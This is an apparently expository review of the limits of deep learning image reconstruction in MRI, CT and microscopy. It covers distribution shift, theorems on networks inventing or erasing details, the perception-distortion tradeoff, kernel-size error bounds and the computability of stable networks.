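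The first test moved from the fastMRI knee scans to 18 knee scans from a Stanford dataset. The two sets show the same body part but differ in several technical ways:

| | fastMRI | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Slice thickness | 3 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Type of scan | Separate 2D slices | One 3D volume |
| Size of the k-space data | 640 × 360 on average | 320 × 320 |

Thinner slices contain less tissue, so they give a weaker signal relative to the noise. Every method scored lower on the Stanford scans than on fastMRI, and structural similarity fell by a similar amount for all of them. Methods that did better on fastMRI generally also did better on the Stanford scans.

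This result depends on a manual correction. E2E-VarNet estimates the missing k-space data, so the different size of the Stanford data affected it particularly badly. Darestani and colleagues increased the resolution of the Stanford data for this network to make the comparison fair. A hospital using the network without this correction would have seen a larger loss.

The losses may also be similar because the Stanford scans are noisier, which may make them harder to reconstruct even for a method trained or tuned on them. In that case, part of the loss comes from the data and not from the mismatch with training.

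The second test avoids this problem by comparing scores on the same images after training on different body parts. The researchers trained or tuned each method on knees and tested it on 100 brain images, then did the reverse with 100 knee images. All the methods did worse on the unfamiliar body part, again by similar amounts. Darestani and colleagues were surprised that the untrained methods lost as much as the trained ones, since the original dataset affects only a few of the untrained methods' settings.

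Methods with similar average losses can fail in different ways. After training on knees, the U-Net and E2E-VarNet left aliasing artefacts in some brain images. These are false repeated patterns that arise when a scan skips parts of k-space, and reconstruction is supposed to remove them. Sparse regularisation left such artefacts with or without the change of body part, while ConvDecoder was more stable in this test. Darestani and colleagues also point to the 2020 fastMRI challenge, in which a change of scanner caused visible artefacts in images reconstructed by trained networks.

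Untrained methods may be easier to repair after a shift. The researchers suggest that a few images from the new scanner, or perhaps even a single undersampled scan, could be enough to retune them. A trained network may need a larger and more varied training set.

### Images that are difficult for every method

Quality can also drop on a familiar scanner with unchanged settings, because some images are harder to reconstruct than others. Darestani and colleagues took five central slices from each of 199 fastMRI knee scans, for a total of 995 images. They reconstructed these images with i-RIM, a successful network from the fastMRI challenge that was not one of the four methods they were testing, and kept the 100 with the lowest structural similarity.

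All four methods did worse on these images by about the same amount. An image that was hard for i-RIM was usually hard for sparse regularisation too, so training alone cannot explain the difficulty. The researchers found that the hard images contained more high-frequency information, such as fine texture and sharp edges. The scans recorded relatively little of k-space at those frequencies, so every method had less data to recover those details from.

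## When does a network invent or erase details?

When a scan records little about a detail, the network has to fill in that part of the image from what it learned in training. It may then add a detail that the object does not have or remove one that it does have. This can happen even with noiseless data, a scanner like those used in training, and a stable network.

### How a stable map adds a detail

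Gottschling and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.1 of their 2023 text and call the effect detail transfer. Take an image x and a detail d, such as a small tumour, and suppose that for some small number δ

‖Ad‖ ≤ δ and ‖Ψ(A(x + d)) − (x + d)‖ ≤ δ

The detail therefore barely affects the measurements, and the map Ψ accurately recovers the image that contains it. Let L be a Lipschitz constant that holds for all measurements, so that the output never moves by more than L times the change in the input. Then, for the image without the detail and any noise e of size at most δ,

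‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

In other words, the map shows the detail anyway.

The proof compares the inputs Ax + e and A(x + d). They differ by e − Ad, which has size at most 2δ, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The output for A(x + d) is within δ of x + d, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

With δ = 0.01 and L = 5, the error is at most 0.11, so a detail of size 1 appears almost unchanged in the wrong image. With L = 100, the bound is 2.01, which is larger than the detail, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the detail appears. The theorem is therefore strongest for stable maps. If the detail lies in the kernel and there is no noise, the two sets of measurements are identical, so the false detail appears with an error of at most δ for any L.

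Suppose adding a detail d to an image x barely changes the measurements. A stable map that accurately recovers x then returns almost the same image for x + d, which erases the detail. By the accuracy-stability theorem, only an unstable map can recover both images.

The theorem does not require a formal definition of a detail. Gottschling and colleagues have in mind a local feature that is clearly visible and relevant to the task, because a viewer may not notice a change in overall texture even if it is numerically large.

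The proof that a network with this behaviour always exists uses a network whose last-layer weights are all zero, so it returns the same image, x + d, for every scan. No one would use such a network, so the example is little evidence of how trained networks behave.

### Two experiments with planted details

Gottschling and colleagues tested detail transfer by adding drawings of a thumb and Mickey Mouse to a brain image from fastMRI. They designed the mouse to lie in the kernel, while the thumb clearly affected the measurements. They then trained a U-Net on this image and 1,200 other brain images, using 20 per cent of k-space.

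After training, the network accurately recovered the brain image with both the mouse and the thumb drawn on it. The researchers then gave it measurements of the same brain with only the thumb, and with neither drawing. The mouse appeared in both reconstructions, although it was in neither image. The thumb appeared only when it was in the image, because the measurements were enough to determine whether it was present.

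The second experiment simulated a CT scan with 50 angles, which gave 18,350 measurements for 65,536 pixels. Here the detail was the word "SIAM", and the researchers made it almost invisible to the scanner rather than completely invisible. They computed the Tikhonov reconstruction of the word and subtracted it from the word itself. This multiplies each pattern by

α / (σ² + α)

where σ is the pattern's singular value and α was 0.01. A pattern with σ = 1 keeps about 1 per cent of its strength, while one with σ = 0.01 keeps 99 per cent.

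Researchers trained a post-processing network on 25,000 images of ellipses and then on 95 real CT images, one of which contained a word. When they gave the network measurements of that patient's image without the word, it added the word. The measurements with and without the word differed, so a sufficiently sensitive network could have distinguished them.

In each experiment, one image was enough to cause the failure, but the false detail appeared only in another version of the same image. Neither experiment shows that a tumour from one patient can appear in someone else's scan, where the measurements usually differ greatly. The theorem does not cover that case either, since it requires two images that are nearly the same apart from the detail.

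Sparse regularisation generally avoids detail transfer if the forward operator has the robust null space property, which means that no sparse detail is almost invisible to the instrument.

### Details that the network removes

A network can also erase a detail that the measurements capture. In their 2020 preprint, Gottschling and colleagues tested a CT network trained to reconstruct images of ellipses. When they added a bird and the SIAM logo to an image of ellipses, the network erased both completely.

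Unlike detail transfer, this loss results largely from distribution shift, as it did with Ell 50, the network that erased every inserted mark in the 2020 tests. Training on more varied images could help.

The network also distorted the ellipse directly above the addition. Gottschling and colleagues found this more troubling, since the training set was full of ellipses. A likely reason is that, with few angles, a new object leaves streaks across the crude image, so the area around the ellipse no longer resembled the training images. An unusual feature, such as a metal implant, might similarly lead a network to distort the normal anatomy next to it.

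### Why a good test result is not enough

Researchers usually test networks on images not used in training, but even a perfect result does not rule out missing or false details. Theorem 4.3 of the 2023 text assumes a map with Lipschitz constant L that recovers every image in a finite set T to within δ, and a detail d with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ/(4L).

The theorem states that infinitely many larger classes of images contain T and make the map fail. Suppose someone draws an image X at random from such a class, and the chance of drawing a member of T is at most q. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − q,

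‖Ψ(AX) − (X + λd)‖ ≤ 2δ

for some number λ of absolute value 1. The map adds the detail if λ = 1 and subtracts it if λ = −1. Other values are possible because MRI images can have complex pixel values.

To prove this, Gottschling and colleagues choose one image x′ from T and add many copies of it to the class, each with a version of the detail and a faint extra pattern. The measurements of a copy differ from those of x′ by less than δ/(2L), so the map's output changes by less than δ/2 and still looks like x′. The map therefore removes the detail from every copy. Gottschling and colleagues call this a hallucination, although the map adds no false detail.

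The set T can include both the training and test images, so this failure differs from overfitting, in which a network does well on training images and badly on test images. However, these classes are built around the map's weakness, and most of their images are variations of a single image. The theorem does not show that real brain scans form such a class, so its high failure probability does not apply to a hospital's patients.

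The second part of the theorem is more encouraging. The faint extra pattern makes the measurements of each copy slightly different from those of x′. An algorithm that is given the construction of the class can use this difference to identify the image, and then produce a network that recovers it to within δ. The network can be different for each measurement. Gottschling and colleagues note that this is plausible, because methods that fit an untrained network to a single scan already work this way.

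This solution requires noise-free measurements and exact arithmetic, and it is unstable. Suppose the detail has size 1, δ is 0.01 and L is 5. Then the images with and without the detail are at least 0.995 apart, but their measurements are less than 0.001 apart. Any rule that recovers both images to within 0.01 therefore has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 975. Knowing the class of images keeps the detail from being lost here, but very little noise would cause it to be lost again.

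### What radiologists found in ordinary scans

The best evidence that such errors happen without planted details comes from the 2020 fastMRI challenge. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes 19 submissions from eight groups. The organisers gave the groups only part of the data from each of 894 brain scans. The competition had three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data.

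Six radiologists then examined six cases from each track, reconstructed by the three highest-scoring teams. They compared each reconstruction with the image from the full data and judged how well it showed the disease. They noticed several false structures:

- At fourfold acceleration, one network produced a false blood vessel. Surgical staples, which disturb the magnetic field around them, may have contributed.
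- At eightfold acceleration, another network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. It also blurred the edges of a tumour.
- A third network added a false sulcus, which is a groove in the surface of the brain, or a prominent vessel.

In other cases, networks turned an abnormality into something that looked like a normal sulcus or vessel. Such errors erase a sign of disease and invent a healthy structure in its place. In at least one case, an artefact seems to have arisen partway through a network, and later layers then made it look like normal anatomy.

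Nobody had searched for a harmful disturbance in these scans. The false vessel and the false cleft both came from unrolled networks, so repeated use of the forward operator did not prevent the errors. However, the organisers had simulated accelerated scans by removing part of the data from full ones, and Muckley and colleagues recommend confirming the results on scans that are actually accelerated.

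The images with false structures had high structural similarity scores. In 16 of the 18 cases, though, the reconstruction with the highest score also received the radiologists' highest rating. The score can therefore rank methods correctly even when a high value doesn't rule out a false vessel.

*Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* also found that better scores do not guarantee a better diagnosis. Compared with zero-filled images in 306 test cases, a U-Net raised structural similarity from 0.68 to 0.78 at fourfold undersampling and from 0.51 to 0.67 at eightfold, but diagnostic performance suffered at both levels. Blurring alone can hide a tumour, so this result does not show whether the network invented details or lost them.

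Several radiologists in the fastMRI challenge said that none of the images at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, notes that the risk of hallucination rises with acceleration. The theory suggests the same, because recording less of k-space enlarges the kernel.

Muckley and colleagues published examples of false structures but no count, so the challenge does not show how often they occur. At the time, the researchers knew of no automated way to measure this. Two public datasets, fastMRI+ and SKM-TEA, now include experts' markings of disease, which lets researchers automate part of the search.

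### Warnings from microscopy

Biologists use similar networks to sharpen images from fluorescence microscopes, which record light from glowing molecules in a specimen. Belthangady and Royer, in *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction*, call hallucination the most serious issue in using deep learning for discovery. They warn that such artefacts can be "challenging, if not impossible, to detect" when no other evidence contradicts them. A biologist studying an unknown structure can't compare the image with known anatomy, as a radiologist can with a knee.

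Gottschling and colleagues give two examples of invented details, both from noise-free test data. The first is DFGAN-SISR, a published network that doubles the resolution of microscope images. It added realistic false features to images of microtubules, the thin filaments that help a cell keep its shape. The second is a network they trained on 10,000 images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a folded membrane inside cells. It used 5 per cent of the full number of measurements and also produced false structures.

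*The promise and peril of deep learning in microscopy* warns that a network may give nonsensical results for an unknown specimen or microscope, which is a failure under distribution shift. The microtubule and membrane networks, however, failed on the kind of specimen they were trained for.

### Why realistic images can be less faithful

A network trained only to minimise the average error tends to produce blurry images, so many developers train networks to produce images that look real. DFGAN-SISR, for example, is a generative adversarial network. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish its outputs from real images, and the first is trained to produce outputs that are hard to distinguish.

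Suppose one patient in ten has a detail of size 1 that lies in the kernel, so the measurements contain no information about which patients have it. The table compares three methods that recover everything else perfectly.

| Method | Average squared error | Patients without the detail | Patients with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the average image | 0.09 | Detail at one-tenth strength | Detail at one-tenth strength |
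| Always leave the detail out | 0.10 | Correct | Detail missing |
| Show the detail at random in 10% of images | 0.18 | False detail in 10% | Detail missing in 90% |

All three methods reproduce the measurements exactly. The average image has the lowest error, but it shows the detail at one-tenth strength, which no real patient has. The random method gives the most realistic set of images, because the detail appears at full strength and as often as it does in real patients. However, its error is twice that of the average image, and 90 per cent of the details it shows are false.

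Blau and Michaeli proved a general version of this conflict in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018). They measure realism by how closely the outputs, taken as a group, match the statistics of real images. Past a certain point, a method can make its outputs more realistic only by increasing its average error. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, so the random method in the table is the worst case.

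The choice of training images can also produce false details. In the example, if half of the training patients had the detail, the random method would show it in half of all later patients, even at a hospital where only one in ten has it. Heckel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of programs that convert one type of medical image into another. The study found that training a network to match the statistics of real images can lead to false features.

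For a rare disease, the more common error is a missing detail. If one patient in a thousand has the detail, the random method shows normal anatomy instead for 99.9 per cent of the patients who have it. This may help explain why some networks in the fastMRI challenge turned abnormalities into normal structures. However, those networks did not choose at random, and the abnormalities may have been partly visible in the data.

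Realism can also conflict with stability. An ordinary network always returns the same image for the same measurements. Suppose half of all patients have a detail in the kernel, and the network must show it at full strength in half of its images. Whether the detail appears can then depend only on something irrelevant in the measurements, such as noise. Some pairs of almost identical measurements must therefore produce two different images, one with the whole detail and one without it.

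*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) proves that when the measurements do not determine the image, a deterministic network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the network approaches both perfect realism and perfect data consistency. The theorem does not apply to methods that use random numbers, because these can return different images for the same measurements without reacting strongly to small changes in the measurements.

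### Generative and diffusion models

Diffusion models use random numbers in this way, so they can be realistic without being unstable. An ideal diffusion model would behave like the random method in the table, choosing each image that fits the data with a probability based on how common it is in the training set, but it would still show false details. Real diffusion models only approximate this ideal, and they can be sensitive to small changes too, as Han and colleagues showed using disturbances transferred from other networks.

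The errors of generative models can be hard to recognise because these models have learned to produce typical images. Gottschling and colleagues point to published face reconstructions in which a generative model put red lipstick on a man and drew eyes on top of sunglasses. In other published examples, noise in the measurements and the forward operator led several generative methods to return realistic faces that looked little like the true one. A classical method would more likely have returned a visibly damaged picture. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging*, a review of another imaging technique, attributes hallucinations to methods relying more on the learned distribution than on the measured data.

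*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes two types of hallucination in diffusion models: artefacts that look implausible (Type I) and plausible details that the measurements do not support (Type II). Type II is more dangerous because a viewer has no reason to doubt the image. The paper notes that relatively few studies have examined how either type arises inside these models, and raises the question of why unsupported details survive the steps that correct the image to fit the data.

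False details can survive partly because a standard correction step, like the data-consistency step in an unrolled network, cannot change anything in the kernel. The step does shrink a false detail that the instrument barely detects, but very slowly. With a singular value of 0.01 and a step size of 1, each correction removes 0.01 per cent of the detail, so about 90 per cent would remain after 1,000 corrections. Larger steps or a more powerful correction would remove it faster, but would also amplify the noise in the measurements.

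## How accurate can any method be, and can training get there?

Different images can produce the same measurements, so no reconstruction method can get its error below a certain minimum. Some theorems give reason to doubt that training can find a method that comes close to this minimum.

### The limit set by missing information

Suppose x belongs to a class of realistic images and the noise e in y = Ax + e has size at most ε. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every image in the class that could have produced y. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of these images, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. Iagaru and colleagues take this definition from a 2023 paper by Gottschling, Campodonico, Antun and Hansen, who proved that no method can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size.

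The proof is short. Let x and x′ be two images in the feasible set of y, and let z be the image that a method returns for y. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖

so at least one of the two errors on the right is at least half of ‖x − x′‖. Choosing the two images that are furthest apart gives a worst-case error of at least half the diameter. A method that returns several images cannot escape this limit if its users judge it by its worst image, because the argument applies to every image it returns.

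Suppose the earlier camera, which records its second pixel at one hundredth of its brightness, now has noise of up to 0.01. Without noise, the image (1, 1) gives the data (1, 0.01). The image (1, 0) gives the same data when noise adds 0.01 to the second measurement. The two images are 1 apart, so the smallest possible worst-case error for this pair is 0.5, which a method achieves by returning (1, 0.5).

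A less noisy camera would lower the limit. Two images can share a measurement only if their noise-free measurements are at most 2ε apart. With ε = 0.001, the second pixels of two such images can differ by at most 0.2, so the limit falls to 0.1. Reducing the noise does not remove the limit for an instrument that records only the sum of two pixels. The images (10, 0) and (0, 10) both give a sum of 10, and they are about 14 apart, so the worst-case error is at least 7 at any noise level.

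Half the diameter is not always attainable. If a feasible set consists of three images, each at distance 1 from the other two, half the diameter is 0.5, but the best output is the centre of the triangle they form, which is about 0.58 from each corner. The exact minimum worst-case error is the Chebyshev radius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set, and it always lies between half the diameter and the full diameter.

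### Limits on the average error

The worst case may be rare, so Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, derived a similar limit for the average error. They take a number of measurements and collect several feasible images for each. If every measurement has the same number of images, the average kernel size is

(average of ‖x − x′‖ᵖ)^(1/p)

over all pairs of images that share a measurement. The choice p = 2 matches the root mean squared error. On the collected images, they prove that

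½ · average kernel size ≤ smallest possible average error ≤ average kernel size

Simple algebra shows that the root mean squared error is smallest when the output for each measurement is the average of its feasible images. When each feasible set contains many images, this minimum error is about 1.41 times the lower bound.

The researchers tested the bounds on localisation microscopy, which estimates the position of a glowing particle from a noisy image. They used four imaging conditions, ranging from a bright particle on a dark background to a dim particle on a bright one. For each condition they took 25 measurements and sampled 1,501 solutions that could explain each one. The table gives the errors in nanometres over all these solutions.

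| Condition | Lower bound | Average of the solutions | Most probable solution | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 4 (worst) | 8.2 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 16.7 |

The error of the average of the solutions was 1.41 times the lower bound in every condition, as expected from the algebra, and only better data could reduce it by this measure. The two estimators on the right had errors roughly 30 to 50 per cent larger than the average's, so a better algorithm could improve on them.

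Sampling thousands of feasible images is often impractical, but for linear instruments a single image gives a lower bound on the error. Let v be the part of an image x that lies in the kernel. Reversing the sign of v gives the image x − 2v, which has the same measurements. The two images are 2‖v‖ apart, so no method can have an average error below ‖v‖ on the pair.

The researchers applied this shortcut to 119 satellite images, where the task was to increase the resolution fourfold. They created more feasible images, enlarging the set to 714. The lower bound on this set was 144.9. Bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that involves no training, had an error of 161.4, and a diffusion model had an error of 184.1.

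A formula that adds little fine detail therefore came within about 11 per cent of the limit. One reason is that the best output for the pair x and x − 2v is their midpoint, x − v, which contains nothing from the kernel. The bound also assumes that the reversed images are as realistic as the originals, which the researchers checked only by eye. If real images contain certain kernel patterns but never their reverse, a method that has learned this could beat the bound on those images.

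The work was partly a response to benchmarks on which very different methods reach almost the same error. Computing the accuracy limit could show whether this plateau comes from the data or the methods, but it requires many feasible images for each measurement, which few real datasets provide.

### Which false details are possible

Iagaru and colleagues use feasible sets to work out which false details a method can produce. Their measurements have the form y = f(x) + e, where f may be non-linear and the noise e is smaller than ε. Most of their results concern methods that are realistic, meaning they return only images from the assumed class, and consistent, meaning those images reproduce the measurements to within the noise level.

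In their definition, a method transfers a false detail d of size η to an image x if x + d also belongs to the class and some set of noise vectors meets two conditions. First, for every noise vector e in the set, all the method's outputs for f(x) + e lie within η of x + d, and at least one lies η or more from x. Second, for at least one e in the set, x + d itself is among the outputs.

Only details that barely show in the data can meet this definition. If a consistent method transfers d to x, then

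‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

Suppose a method reconstructs x + d from a measurement of the image x, where d is a false tumour. The measurement is within ε of f(x) because x produced it. If the method is consistent, its output must fit the data, so the measurement is also within ε of f(x + d). Then f(x) and f(x + d) differ by at most 2ε, so a consistent method cannot add a false tumour that would change the measurements by more than that.

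The detail-transfer theorem of 2023 gave sufficient conditions for a false detail. Iagaru and colleagues give conditions that are also necessary, for any η up to half the size of d. A realistic, consistent method transfers d to x if and only if its error on x + d is at most η for all the corresponding noise vectors and it returns x + d exactly for at least one of them. This is because every measurement involved could have come from either image, so an output that is accurate if the truth is x + d is a hallucination if the truth is x.

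This lets a tester look for hallucinations without knowing the true image. The tester needs an image that the method recovers accurately and a realistic version of that image that lacks the detail but could have produced the same data.

The feasible set also limits how large a false detail can be. Both x and x + d belong to the feasible set of the same measurement, so the size of d cannot exceed the set's diameter. The error of a realistic, consistent method therefore never exceeds the kernel size. No method can guarantee an error below half the kernel size, so the worst-case error of a realistic, consistent method is at most twice the smallest possible.

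The two-pixel camera shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that (1, 0) and (1, 1) are the only realistic images and that either could have produced the data (1, 0.005). A method that returns only realistic images has to choose one of them, and its error is 1 if the truth is the other. Returning (1, 0.5) would halve the worst-case error, but (1, 0.5) is not a realistic image.

### Why some false details are unavoidable

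Another theorem by Iagaru and colleagues shows that a realistic, consistent method that returns one image per measurement cannot avoid all false details. If the feasible set of y has a diameter D above zero, then for every η below D/2, the set contains an image to which the method transfers a false detail of size η. This is because some image in the feasible set is at least D/2 from the output. If that image is the truth, the output is wrong by at least D/2 and still looks realistic.

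The same conclusion holds for a consistent method that returns several images, if they all lie within η of each other. It also holds for any realistic method whose output changes by at most η under the possible noise, even if it is not consistent. Iagaru and colleagues therefore conclude that jittering, which adds noise to the training measurements, does not protect against hallucinations.

The theorem guarantees only that the output will be wrong for some possible object. That object may be extremely rare among real patients, so the theorem doesn't give the rate of false details in practice. A method can also avoid the theorem's conditions by returning either a varied set of images that covers the alternatives or a blurred average that is not realistic. A method that returns a single sharp, realistic image consistent with the measurements can't avoid them, so only better measurements, lower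 noise or a narrower class of images can lower the limit.

### Estimating the limit from example images

Nobody has a complete list of realistic brain scans, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate feasible sets from example images. One algorithm computes the noise-free measurements of every example and keeps the examples whose measurements lie within ε of y. A second algorithm finds the largest distance between any two of the remaining images.

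The estimated diameter may be too small, because examples may be missing, but it is never too large. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit on the worst-case error, though false details may be larger than the full estimate. The estimate approaches the true diameter as the number of random examples grows, if the sampling can reach every part of the class. If no example fits the data, the method produces no estimate.

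The researchers blurred 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and shrank them to 12 by 12. They trained the same network at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving out the digits 1, 3 and 4. No two images in the collection had identical small versions, so the kernel size without noise was zero. The network trained without noise recovered the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including those of the three digits left out of training.

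The closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 could make some digits indistinguishable. At that level the network returned some false digits, and at 0.6 it returned more and worse ones. It reconstructed one 4 as a 9. In the area where the two digits differ, the outputs differed from the true image by at least 0.90 per pixel, compared with 0.37 for an accurate reconstruction of another digit. Distribution shift probably contributed, since a network that was never trained on 4s is likely to reconstruct an ambiguous image as a 9.

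**Satellite images.** The task was to turn images with 10-metre pixels into images with 2.5-metre pixels. The dataset had only 179 image pairs, too few for whole images to share a measurement, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 patches. Each patch was 16 by 16 pixels at high resolution and 4 by 4 at low.

Many patches then had several possible solutions. A diffusion model's errors, measured against the two solutions furthest apart, were close to half the estimated diameter. The model was therefore predicting values near the middle of the feasible set, which made its output less sharp. However, treating patches separately can exaggerate the ambiguity. For one patch of forest, the algorithm returned farmland as an alternative, which fits the data but is unlikely given the surrounding trees.

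**Brain MRI.** The researchers simulated single-coil scans at eightfold acceleration from more than 16,500 fastMRI slices. The automatic search failed because even the closest pairs of slices had measurements that a U-Net could tell apart. The researchers instead made pairs by hand, taking a detail from one scan, removing everything the scanner would detect, and blending the remainder into another scan.

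Scans with added blood vessels, removed blood vessels or a pineal cyst all looked realistic after this treatment. None of the changes appeared in the U-Net's images, so the network would have missed them in real scans. In one example, the researchers also added noise to the measurements of a scan with a pasted anomaly. In the area of the anomaly, every output was nearly a hundred times closer to the network's first reconstruction, which lacked the anomaly, than to the scan that contained it. Much of a larger mass showed in the measurements, so removing that part distorted it, and a consistent method could not have invented the original mass.

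The researchers also generated 2,000 image pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and kept the 1,686 that passed their checks. The U-Net's worst-case error was rarely as low as half the distance between the two images, but was of the same order of magnitude. Some errors exceeded the full distance, because two images cannot represent a whole feasible set.

### Why a small training error is not enough

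An optimal map is a reconstruction map with the smallest possible worst-case error over a class of images. In Theorem 4.10 of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues prove that a map with a small training error may be far from optimal, even when the data contain no noise.

In the simplest case, two images, x₁ and x₂, have the same measurements and are a distance of 2 apart. If the training set contains only x₁, a perfectly trained network returns x₁ for both, so its error on x₂ is 2. The optimal map returns the midpoint and has an error of 1 on each image. Any map with a training error below 1 is therefore worse than optimal.

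The theorem also covers ill-conditioned operators. Let σ be the smallest singular value of A, and consider maps with a Lipschitz constant L such that Lσ < 1. For every K of at least 2, there are infinitely many classes of images, each with training sets of K pairs, for which the following holds. No map with an error of at most δ on all K pairs is optimal for the class, where

δ < (1 − Lσ)/4

Such maps cannot even come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The class may have as few as K + 1 images, so the training set may lack just one of them. For the two-pixel camera, σ is 0.01, so the theorem applies to a map with L = 50 if its training error is below 0.125.

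For undersampled Fourier data with the usual scaling, the singular values counted in the theorem all equal 1, so the theorem applies only to maps with L below 1. The two-image argument applies for any L, because it uses images with identical measurements.

The second part of the theorem describes classes of images on which no map with Lσ < 1 can have an error of δ or less for every image, so training cannot produce such a map. Good results on separate test images would not rule out the problem in the first part, because the K pairs can include the test set.

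In the two-image example, the optimal output is the midpoint, which does not appear in the training data. A network can still learn to return it if the training set contains both images equally often, because the midpoint then has the lowest average squared error. But suppose that (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the same data and that 90 per cent of the training images are (1, 0). The network then learns to return (1, 0.1), which has the lowest average squared error but a worst-case error of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the midpoint.

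Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal, since ordinary training is not designed to minimise the worst case. The theorem also uses specially constructed image classes and does not show that real scans form such a class. The failed search in fastMRI suggests that whole slices from different patients rarely have nearly the same measurements. The pasted vessels and cyst suggest that pairs of images differing in one small detail are a more realistic concern.

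### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Sometimes a stable and accurate network exists, but no training algorithm can reliably compute it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved this in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022) for networks that should return the solution of a sparse-regularisation problem. The training algorithm can read the forward operator, the measurements and the example solutions to any finite number of digits, as in real computing, where a number such as √2 cannot be stored exactly.

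A small example shows how an algorithm can fail. An instrument takes one measurement,

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂

with a and b close to 1, and the goal is the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a is even slightly larger than b, the solution is (y/a, 0). If b is larger, it is (0, y/b). In both cases a very simple, stable network computes the solution.

However, a and b may agree in every digit that the algorithm has read. It can't keep reading until they differ, because if they are equal it would never stop. With y = 0.01, the two candidate solutions are about 0.014 apart, so the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below about 0.007. Returning their midpoint, (0.005, 0.005), achieves that error. The algorithm can therefore guarantee two correct digits, meaning an error of at most 0.01, but not three. Choosing a candidate by tossing a coin gives the right answer only half the time.

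The theorem itself says that for every whole number K above 2 and every positive whole number L, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which all of the following are true:

- No training algorithm computes a network correct to K digits for every problem in the class. A randomised algorithm cannot do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 1 digits for every problem in the class. But no algorithm that does this, even a randomised one, can work with a number of training samples fixed in advance.
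- Some algorithm computes a network correct to K − 2 digits for every problem in the class, using at most L training samples.

For example, if K = 6 and L = 1,000, four digits of accuracy are possible with 1,000 samples, five may require arbitrarily many, and six are impossible with any amount of data.

The class depends on the choice of K and L. The theorem rules out one algorithm that succeeds on every problem in the class, but any single problem may still be solvable. For example, someone who knew which of a and b was larger could write down the right network immediately.

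This result has few implications for ordinary scans. If K is 10, the missing digit is far smaller than the noise in any medical image. If K is 3, the loss could be visible, but the problems in the class are specially constructed. Accuracy in the theorem also means closeness to the exact solution of the regularisation problem, not to the true object. In the example, (0.005, 0.005) fits the data and has almost the same penalty as the exact solution, so the measurements give no reason to think it is a worse picture of the object.

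*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a network with a fixed architecture gives a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the training loss of a certain shallow network. This is a weaker obstacle, because a network with different weights may still compute nearly the same function.

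### Networks with a stability guarantee

The failure in the small example depends on two sparse solutions that fit almost equally well. The robust null space property excludes such cases because it ensures that different sparse images have sufficiently different measurements. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen use a version of this property to construct provably stable networks that an algorithm can compute, which they call fast iterative restarted networks (FIRENETs).

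A FIRENET is an unrolled network based on a sparse regularisation algorithm that periodically restarts from its latest image. Its designers calculate the weights from the forward operator instead of learning them from training images. The guarantee covers images that are sparse in levels, meaning that they have few large wavelet coefficients, with a separate limit on the number at each scale.

The error of a FIRENET is at most a constant times the sum of the noise, the image's departure from sparsity, and a term that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Reducing that term from 0.001 to 0.000001 therefore takes about twice as many layers. Wu and colleagues cite FIRENET as a good example of an accurate and stable network but consider it difficult to train a network to that standard.

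Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also combined a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, the network that had failed to reconstruct a faint heart in the 2020 tests. They used AUTOMAP's output as the FIRENET's starting image, and the combined network was stable against worst-case perturbations.

FIRENETs show that neural networks are not inherently unstable. But a FIRENET is essentially a classical method in the form of a network, so, like classical methods, it can lose a real detail that is not sparse or that barely shows in the measurements.

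Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022), in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, prove a different kind of guarantee. They assume that d numbers are enough to describe the possible solutions, that the instrument takes D measurements with D larger than d, and that each solution gives different data. They also assume that small changes in noise-free data correspond to limited changes in the solution. Then a network Ψ exists that approximates the true inverse as closely as desired and, for sufficiently weak Gaussian noise η, satisfies

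average of ‖Ψ(y + η) − Ψ(y)‖² ≤ C · (d/D) · average of ‖η‖²

The noise-free measurements form a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. The network responds only to the part of the noise that runs along this surface. With d = 10 and D = 1,000, the output typically changes by about a tenth of the size of the noise, multiplied by a constant C that is large if the inverse itself is sensitive.

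Lerma Pineda and Petersen also prove that training on randomly perturbed data can lead to such a network. The proof does not guarantee that gradient-based training, the usual method, will find it, but in their numerical tests such training found networks with the same stability for many problems. The theory covers several non-linear problems, such as finding an unknown coefficient in the equation for a bending beam.

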